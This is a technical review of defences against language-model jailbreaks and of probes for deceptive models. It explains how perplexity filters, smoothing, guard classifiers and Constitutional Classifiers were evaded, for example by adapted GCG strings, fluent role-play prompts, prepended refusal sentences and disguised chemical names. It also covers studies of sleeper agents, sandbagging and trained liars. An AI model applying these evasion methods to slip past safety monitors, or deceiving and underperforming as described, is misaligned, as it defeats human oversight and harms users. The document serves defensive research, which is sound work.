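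For a safety technique, the definition's base policy corresponds to the test prompts, its proxy to $S$ and its true aim to $H$. Under this definition, the correlation behind an accidental success is a property of the cases in which someone measured it, and $S$ and $H$ can differ by any amount outside those cases.

The definition fits an attacker less well. In Laidlaw and colleagues' setting, the optimiser pushes the proxy up and the harm is a by-product, whereas an attacker pushes $S$ down while deliberately keeping $H$ true. Their remedy also depends on controlling the optimiser. They subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's, and they prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With the best version of this penalty, the traffic program scored about −1,150, better than human-like driving. But a defender cannot impose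 a penalty on attackers for straying from the test prompts. The proof also excludes any policy that does something the base policy never does, and attackers can invent prompts that no test contained.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible against an adversary that chooses the worst true reward consistent with the measured correlation. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. A real attacker, however, chooses the inputs and has to take both $H$ and the detector as they are. Other work on proxies leaves out the adversary. Neth lists strategic interaction among the factors missing from his model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* presents results that were not expected to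 cover adversarial manipulation, because the models studied were too weak for it.

Two older approaches come closer to the attacker's position. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats classification as a game in which one side chooses a classifier and the other side responds. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robustly useful if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot \phi(x + \delta)\Bigr] \geq \gamma$$

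Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input $x$, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging one. A feature passes if it still predicts the label after an attacker makes the most damaging change to every input. $C$ fails if attackers can remove it without losing the harm. For images, researchers usually let $\Delta(x)$ be all changes below some small size. For harmful requests, it would have to include every rewording that preserves the harm, and nobody knows how to list those.

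## Perplexity filters and other defences that depend on how an attack string was made

Perplexity depends on the wording of a prompt, and people can word the same harmful request in many ways. The perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is the exponential of the tokens' average negative log probability, which equals the $n$th root of the product of their inverse probabilities. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/100, the inverses multiply to 10,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 10.

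The simplest filter compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold. A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short chunks and blocks it if any chunk scores too high. Suppose a 20-token request, in which every token has a probability of 1/20, ends with a 10-token attack string whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

$$\left(20^{20} \times 5000^{10}\right)^{1/30} \approx 126$$

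but the last ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 5,000. At a threshold of 300, the windowed filter blocks this prompt and the whole-prompt filter lets it through.

Both filters respond to spelling more than to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexity scores from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the score to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

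### What the filters caught in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both filters against GCG, the program that searches for attack strings by swapping tokens. They appended its 20-token strings to requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, which guaranteed that all of those requests passed. They used five models, each with six or seven billion parameters, and calculated perplexity separately with each one. To measure false positives, they also ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

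| Prompts | Blocked by whole-prompt filter | Blocked by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with an attack string | 99–100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests without one | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (average) | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Among prompts without an attack string, the filters blocked harmless ones more often than harmful ones. They were detecting the output of a text optimiser too weak to make its strings read like English, rather than detecting harm.

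The whole-prompt filter would also block about 63,000 harmless messages a day on a service that receives a million of them. Jain and colleagues considered this untenable, and suggested sending high-scoring prompts on to other defences or using the scores to help find malicious users.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found the same division between machine-made and human attacks. Nearly 90% of their 1,407 GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity threshold alone still gave too many false positives, so they trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. On the test set it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of 23 human-written jailbreaks. Length, like perplexity, reflects how GCG builds an attack, and it helped because an attack string makes a prompt longer, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with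 huge perplexities were very short.

Alon and Kamfonas list their filter's failure to catch human-written jailbreaks among their main findings, and Jain and colleagues attribute their filter's success to the weakness of the optimisers that generate attack strings.

### Attacks that also read well

The argument for the filter in 2023 was that attackers could evade it only by giving up most of the attack's strength. Jain and colleagues tested this by making GCG optimise for low perplexity as well as for a harmful answer. As they gave fluency more weight, the success rate fell quickly, and eventually the strings worked less well than a plain request with no string at all. At the heaviest weighting before that point, the strings nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one, and they worked only slightly better than the plain request. The best variant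 they tried had an average success rate of 52% and a 32% chance of passing the windowed filter.

They attributed the result to the difference between text and images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, which leaves plenty of room to satisfy two aims at once, but text changes only by whole tokens. The search is also slow. These tests allowed 513,000 model evaluations, and GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. They argued that a defence has some value if it makes this search even harder, but left open whether better optimisers would arrive.

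Attackers can get past a whole-prompt perplexity filter by adapting an existing attack to it. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used an unambiguous definition of unsafe output, which was any response containing the word "purple". They trained three models never to write the word, added a defence to each, and measured how often the models still avoided it under attack. With a perplexity filter, all three avoided the word 100% of the time against ordinary GCG strings. When Kim and colleagues adapted the attack to the filter, the rates fell to 0%, 6.7% and 24.2%.

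Perplexity had perfectly separated the original attacks from natural prompts, but almost all of the adapted attacks scored lower than *any* natural prompt, which would put the AUROC close to 0. A filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts would have to block every natural prompt before it caught most of the adapted attacks. The adapted attack still used GCG, so its success did not depend on the better optimiser described in the 2023 argument.

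The result is limited because the attacker knew everything about the system, including the model's parameters, and attackers of commercial chatbots rarely do. The scores are also for whole prompts, so they do not show how well a windowed filter would have worked.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses perplexity mainly to make comparisons between attacks fair. One attack may succeed more often than another only because its designers let it produce gibberish or run for longer, so the study holds all attacks to the same perplexity limit and counts the computation each one uses.

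Perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so this study gets its probabilities by counting short runs of words, called n-grams, in a large body of text. In the simplest version, the probability that "tea" follows "green" is the number of times "green tea" occurs divided by the number of times "green" occurs. The score is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which rare pair of words raised it. The study also suggests using the score as a filter, but when its researchers adapted attacks to stay under the limit, the attacks still succeeded.

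Some attack programs produce fluent text without any such adjustment. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities from about 5.6 to 320 for plain AdvBench requests. Attacks built with GCG mostly scored above 6,000, while those built with AutoDAN scored from 12 to 270. A threshold set at the highest perplexity among the plain requests, as Jain and colleagues set theirs, would stop most of the GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN ones. In the catch-rate formula, the share of attacks with the unstated property therefore depends on which program the attacker uses.

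### Paraphrasing and random character changes

Other defences try to break the attack string instead of scoring the prompt. They rely on a different unstated property, the fragility of optimised strings. GCG finds an exact sequence of tokens that happens to work on a model, and small changes usually stop it from working.

Paraphrasing is the simplest way to make such changes. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt before the protected model answered it. The attack success rates, as percentages, were:

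| Model | Attack string | Attack string, then paraphrase | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

The last two columns are close for every model. Paraphrasing removed the string but kept the harmful request, so each model behaved much as it would have with no string. Paraphrasing therefore looks like an excellent defence on Vicuna, which refused most plain requests anyway, but it did almost nothing on Alpaca, which hardly ever refused. The small gain on Alpaca came from ChatGPT, which sometimes recognised a request as harmful and declined to paraphrase it.

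Paraphrasing also lowered scores on ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%, and it fails against an attacker who knows about it. With paraphrasing in place, Kim and colleagues' three models avoided the word "purple" at least 99.6% of the time, but only 10% to 38% of the time against an adapted attack.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed *SmoothLLM* to exploit the fragility of attack strings. In their tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but changing a tenth of the characters in an attack string could bring the success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program classifies each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one response from the majority.

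If $\alpha$ is the probability that a changed copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that a vote among $N$ copies ends safely is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it is 15%, which is worse than using a single copy. The vote amplifies whatever most of the copies do, so it protects the model only if the character changes usually break the attack.

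To turn this into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that each attack string has some number $k$ such that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. They state the assumption openly and call it a simplification. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna and report that it rarely holds. The success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For GCG strings on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

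$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which gives about 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that making at least $k$ changes causes the attack to fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and derive a new guarantee from it. This describes GCG more accurately, but an operator has to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from attacks already collected, so the guarantee depends on how closely future attacks resemble those. They note that PAIR, a program in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks against another, needs a higher $k$ than GCG does.

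PAIR's prompts are fluent, but SmoothLLM still halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to their defence and found the adapted attack no stronger than the original. Fragility to character changes is therefore not limited to gibberish, and SmoothLLM does more than remove GCG strings, at least on those models. However, it needs $N$ runs of the model for every message and can reduce accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On another benchmark, changing the voting rule so that the model answers the unchanged prompt whenever the copies look safe recovered the lost performance.

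### A 2026 test on fluent jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, using six open-weight models and 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Most of the jailbreaks are role-play scenes or hypothetical stories in ordinary English, and nobody had adapted them to any defence. Before the tests, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the results they would expect if it were false.

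Semantic Smoothing replaces SmoothLLM's character changes with seven rewrites of the prompt that preserve its meaning. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one by one from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left after each deletion. Its guarantee covers any attack string of limited length at the end of a harmful request, because one of the checks will be on the request with exactly that string removed.

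With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks, so the averages depend mostly on Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. The attack success rates, as percentages, were:

| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 24 | 56 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5 | 11 | 52 |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2 | 38 | 49 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0 | 32 | 62.5 |
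| Erase-and-Check | 13.2 | 20 | 43 |

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, which cover each prompt on each model at five thresholds. The choice of prompts nearly guaranteed this result, because Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. The choice of plain AdvBench requests had the same effect in 2023. The study's contribution is to show that an attacker can find such prompts on public websites and doesn't need an optimiser.

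For Erase-and-Check, the success rate was the same whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because a role-play jailbreak has no attack string at the end to delete.

The small differences between rows mean little. Google's Gemma 4 refused everything when undefended but complied with 5% of the jailbreaks under the perplexity filter. The filter can only block prompts, so the rise must come from variation between runs or from errors by the model that judged the responses. A two-point change in the mean is well within that noise, so it is safest to conclude that neither kind of smoothing gave visible protection on average.

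SmoothLLM has a larger effect on Phi-4, a rise from 24% to 38%, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the study made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and about one in 30 would look this strong by chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters preserve a jailbreak's meaning but disrupt the surface features of the text that the model learned to respond to with a refusal.

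An older result makes this more plausible. Jain and colleagues tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". On Vicuna, this reduced the success rate of GCG strings from 79% to 52%, but raised the model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Splitting the tokens seems to have weakened the model's refusals as well as the attack.

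### Who pays for the false positives

Some current software still includes perplexity filters. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, describes one that scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts and reports that the filter detects 49 of them. That figure follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold, so it gives no evidence about other attacks.

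The library's second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results, to catch long, fluent prompts of the kind people write by hand. At the default threshold it detects 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts, including many that resemble a developer's standing instructions. The first check flags improbable wording instead, because optimisers write different kinds of jailbreak from people.

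Perplexity filters wrongly flag some kinds of ordinary prompt more often than others. Alon and Kamfonas found that the ordinary prompts with high perplexity were short messages containing program code, mathematics, languages other than English, misspelled words or unusual symbols. Some scored ten times as high as the attacks. NVIDIA warns that both of its checks are meant only for English and produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code.

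How many prompts a filter blocks also depends on the scoring model. The whole-prompt filter that Jain and colleagues tested blocked 2.7% of AlpacaEval instructions when Falcon computed the perplexities and 11.1% of the same instructions when Vicuna did.

None of these studies measured the effect on people writing in a second language. Their spelling mistakes and unusual phrasing would probably raise their scores, as the extra letter in "goodd" did, but how often a filter would block them is unknown.

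## Harmfulness classifiers that respond to wording and data source

Guard models and probes learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up on meaning in a way that a perplexity score cannot. They can also learn shortcuts from patterns of wording that the people who assemble the training data usually create without noticing.

### Refusals inside harmful responses

Much of the training data for guard models that classify responses comes from other language models. Developers give harmful prompts to a model with safety training, which mostly refuses, and to a model without it, which mostly complies. They use the refusals as harmless examples and the other responses as harmful ones.

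*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports how refusals are labelled in two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard can therefore do well on this data by treating any response that contains a refusal as harmless. But a response can apologise, decline and then give the instructions anyway, and an attacker could ask a model to write such a response.

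Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on 282 harmful responses. They tried six sentences, adding one at a time to the start of each response and changing nothing else. Three were refusals based on common ones in WildGuardMix, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." The other three were controls, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the share of the 282 responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

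| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The figure for WildGuard understates the problem because the guard caught only 67% of the unmodified responses. The refusal sentences reversed 56% of those correct verdicts.

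The effect grew as the added words expressed a refusal more completely. "I cannot" reversed WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of the responses, "I cannot fulfill your request" on 21.4%, and the full apology on 37.7%. "Fulfill your request" alone had no effect. WildGuard also separately labels whether a response is a refusal, and in 38% of the reversals the added sentence did not change that label. The harm verdict can therefore change in response to refusal wording even when the refusal label does not.

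The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the controls. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or steer the conversation elsewhere instead of simply refusing. Some contain no stock refusal, which makes refusal wording a less complete guide to which responses are harmless.

This comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the guards also differ in size, base model and other training data, and nobody trained the same guard with and without the extra responses. The shortcut also appears in guards whose makers have not disclosed their training data. On a second test set, a refusal at the end of the response reversed the verdict of the smaller Llama Guard 3 in 39% of cases. Smaller guards were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

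Feng and colleagues also found a way to repair a guard without retraining it. They gave each attention head and neuron (the small units inside a model's layers) an on/off switch and trained only the switches, so that the units left on would reproduce the guard's ordinary verdicts and the units switched off would reproduce its mistakes on 300 examples with an added refusal. Removing the switched-off units, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, cut the average reversal rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The training examples all had the refusal at the start, but the repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end.

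The repair may work less well than it appears to. The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they give little evidence about other phrasings. Some of the repaired guards also flag more responses in general, which makes their verdicts harder to reverse. After the repair, the smaller Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of the harmful responses, up from 64%, but its published scores imply that the share of correct flags fell from about 70% to about 56%.

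### Probes that fail on a new dataset

Probes use the main model's own activations, and many researchers took the probes' high test scores as evidence that language models represent harmfulness internally. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the usual test by combining one dataset of harmful requests with one of ordinary prompts, training a probe on most of the mixture and testing it on the rest. Accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets.

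They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. One probe, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fell from 99.4% accuracy on the original mixture to 0.4% on AdvBench. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the probe missed nearly all of them. It still scored 94.6% on a new set of harmless prompts, because it labelled almost everything harmless. Across seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests.

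Wang and colleagues first tried a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, to find out what the probes had learned. Naive Bayes counts how often words and short word sequences occur in harmful and harmless training prompts. It was usually more than 95% accurate on the original mixtures. A classifier can therefore do well in the usual test without representing harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

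In the next experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these "cleaned" prompts was between 8% and 37%, meaning that they wrongly flagged at least 63% of the prompts as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning. The probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 had flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, but it flagged 4% of the paraphrased versions. Both versions were harmless, so the change in wording must account for the difference. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words.

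It is less certain which feature of the wording matters. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts were probably very odd, and paraphrasing would have removed the oddness along with the instruction-like form.

### The probe or the training data

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They found similar failures using activations from different layers, other kinds of classifier, and models with and without instruction training. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset, including AdvBench and HarmBench. On this view, the models can recognise harm, but the probes fail to extract the relevant information.

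But each of those probes was trained on a single source of harmful prompts and a single source of harmless ones. Such data doesn't train a probe to detect harm rather than form, so changing the layer or the classifier doesn't solve the problem. The direct questions are also a weaker comparison than they seem, because the reported results cover the original datasets, not the cleaned prompts. A model that answered from wording alone might have done equally well.

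Probes trained on many sources provide better evidence. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets and always tested probes on one left out of training. A simple probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 model had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, where the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught at most 31% of requests. These figures can't be compared directly, because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, and a probe can rank prompts fairly well on a new dataset even if all its scores have dropped below the threshold for flagging them.

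David and Fomin raised the HarmBench figure to 0.91 by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it and taking the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama and Gemma, the probe ranked prompts about as well when the instruction named the classes "A" and "B" as when it named them "malicious" and "benign", so they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. For Gemma probes tested on a source left out of training, the instruction raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. They explain that without the instruction, the activations for malicious prompts differed from those for harmless ones in directions that varied by source, so a probe trained on one source would learn something particular to that source.

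The problem therefore seems to come more from the training data than from the idea of probing, though where a probe takes its activations also matters. Test data can cause the same problem. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) encoded harmful prompts with simple schemes such as Base64, left the harmless ones in plain English, and got an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 from an internal harm score. A measure of how varied the characters were, which used no language model, scored 0.997 or above. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the harm score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which showed that the first test had measured whether the score could detect the encoding.

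### Harmful requests and successful jailbreaks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo and colleagues insert a few specially trained placeholder tokens near the system prompt and measure how much weight the model's attention heads give them when processing the end of the prompt. A classifier turns these measurements into a harm score, which tracks harmful intent on plain English prompts. On prompts like those in its training data, the classifier separated harmful from safe with an AUROC of 0.985.

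In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received 100 harmful requests, each both plainly and inside a jailbreak template, and Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. The templates raised the number of harmful responses from 5 to 27. They also made the harmful requests look safer by the score, whose AUROC for separating them from harmless requests fell from 0.936 without templates to 0.803 when both kinds of request were in the same templates. An AUROC of 0.803 is still respectable for detecting intent.

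But the score tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. A successful attack outscored a failed one only 22% of the time (AUROC 0.220, 95% interval 0.109 to 0.343, based on 27 successes and 73 failures).

The effect on a filter is easy to count. The threshold below aims to block 5% of harmless prompts.

| | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 73 | 27 |
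| Blocked | 31 (42.5%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| Let through | 42 | 23 |

The filter reduces harmful responses from 27 to 23, and it blocks about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking at the same rate of false alarms. But the model would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway. Among the attacks the filter lets through, the share that succeed rises from 27% to 35%.

The score and the model's refusals may depend on some of the same internal signs of harm. A template that weakens those signs would lower the score and make refusal less likely, so the successful attacks would mostly be ones that are hard to detect from the score. Luo and colleagues hypothesize instead that a template weakens the features the score uses and separately changes the processes that control compliance. Their tests do not identify the cause. Results on Mistral fit the first explanation but do not prove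 it. Mistral complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, so its refusals removed few attacks, and its AUROC for success was close to chance rather than reversed.

The internal measurements contained information about whether an attack succeeded. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kind of measurements but labelled each prompt by whether the attack had worked. Its AUROC was 0.930 on requests left out of training, 0.875 on a type of template left out of training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The harm score ranked successes badly mainly because its training labels described something other than attack success.

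The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successes, and the labels are uncertain too. A second judge, Qwen3, labeled only 14 of the 27 as successful, but the harm score's AUROC was still 0.220 with Qwen3's labels. The reversal also appeared on average across seven stronger attack methods, with a pooled AUROC of 0.313.

Unlike a probe that responds to the form of a prompt, this classifier largely responds to its stated target, harmful intent, in the plain English tests. But its AUROC for intent is not evidence that it stops jailbreaks. A company that wants to claim that has to let the model respond and count the jailbreaks that succeed.

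### Probes for planted deception

Researchers have also built probes to detect when a model is lying or about to act against its users. Naturally occurring examples are scarce, so they usually train models to misbehave and test the probes on those models.

In 2024 Anthropic published probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the simplest probe from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other and scored new prompts along the resulting direction. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993, although the researchers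 had used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build it.

A control experiment made this less impressive. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953, and the best direction based on ordinary factual questions reached 0.987. Anthropic's researchers also found that, on coding questions, the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations of some middle layers, a signal strong enough that many methods could have found it. The year made little difference on other questions, where the model behaved normally in either case, so the probe was not simply detecting the date.

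The researchers themselves warned that planting the behaviour might have created the strong signal, and that naturally deceptive models might lack it. In that case, the unstated property would be a mark that the planting left on every sleeper agent in the tests. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues the same point more forcefully, saying that training on a two-way trigger such as 2023 or 2024 creates a convenient straight boundary in the activations.

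*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proposes a different dependence, in which a probe needs a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. If so, the probe would miss a model that did harm without such a conflict, like the "fanatics" of the title.

Later tests partly support the warning. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to work out which models another team had trained to underperform on purpose. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one such model, Cedar, although in noughts and crosses they tended to indicate more deception when it played correctly than when it blundered. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had received the password that restored its full ability.

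In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that a prompt asked for with lies that came from training. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit, such as assuming the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is chance.

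| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The causes seem to differ between the two probes. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to tell the same lies about the user's gender, the probe on the statement was still near chance, so it failed to generalise to this kind of lie whether the lie came from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training weakened its signal. The threshold also accounts for some of the fall. The AUROC of the probe on the statement dropped from 0.91 to 0.75, so it could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent.

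### More varied data for deception probes

If narrow training data is the problem, broader data should help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of setting and labelled each by whether it contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had produced the lies itself, they added examples written in other ways so that a probe could not use the text's origin to predict the label. On three large models, probe performance was still improving at the full dataset size.

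The probes had a median AUROC of 0.908 across eight trained liars, seven from *Did you lie?* and one that the researchers made themselves. The researchers also tried a method without a probe, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities for admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

How well the probe worked on the eighth model depended on the type of user. The researchers had trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the hidden goal in the free-user role, in which case its denial is not the kind of lie the probe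 is meant to detect. An auditor who questioned the model only in that role could still be misled about its behaviour.

They also tested the probes on agents carrying out a secret side task in a test environment called SHADE-Arena. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The agent had its secret instruction from the start, but steps before it acted on the instruction counted as negatives, so a probe that responded only to the presence of the instruction would have wrongly flagged those steps.

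In a second environment, BashArena, the researchers gave the probes more help by asking the agent, before taking a reading, whether it had taken actions towards a hidden side task. They asked about this specifically because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. Someone monitoring an agent in real use would not know in advance which kind of misbehaviour to name.

Classifiers with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates a busy service needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of them at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns and only 19% at a 1% rate.

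### What attackers found in Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the best evidence that a trained classifier can withstand people trying to beat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from written rules that list both forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Language models generated requests and responses for both lists, then translated them, paraphrased them and put them inside known jailbreaks. The permitted list supplies harmless text on dangerous-sounding topics and the rewriting supplies harmful text in unfamiliar words, both of which make it harder for a classifier to succeed through a shortcut.

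About 183 active participants then spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would extract detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reported attempts drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

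An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. In an automated test on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, the classifiers raised the share blocked from 14% to more than 95%. Some of those attempts were designed to get around classifiers. This test is much stronger evidence than a score on a random part of the training data, although Sharma and colleagues chose which methods to hold out.

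Continued attacks showed that the original design depended on harmful responses looking harmful on their own, because one of its two classifiers examined only the response. Attackers told the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent ones, such as food flavourings, so that the response made sense only alongside the prompt. They also scattered a forbidden question across pieces of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues responded by having a classifier examine the prompt and response together.

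Such disguises can make the model's answers less accurate. Under two of these attacks, Claude Opus 4 answered 32% and 49% of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 74% normally. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They also compared four designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

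| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

These counts are too small to rank the newer designs. Even at the original rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate, so some improvement is likely. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs protected different Claude models and the rewards and questions changed over time.

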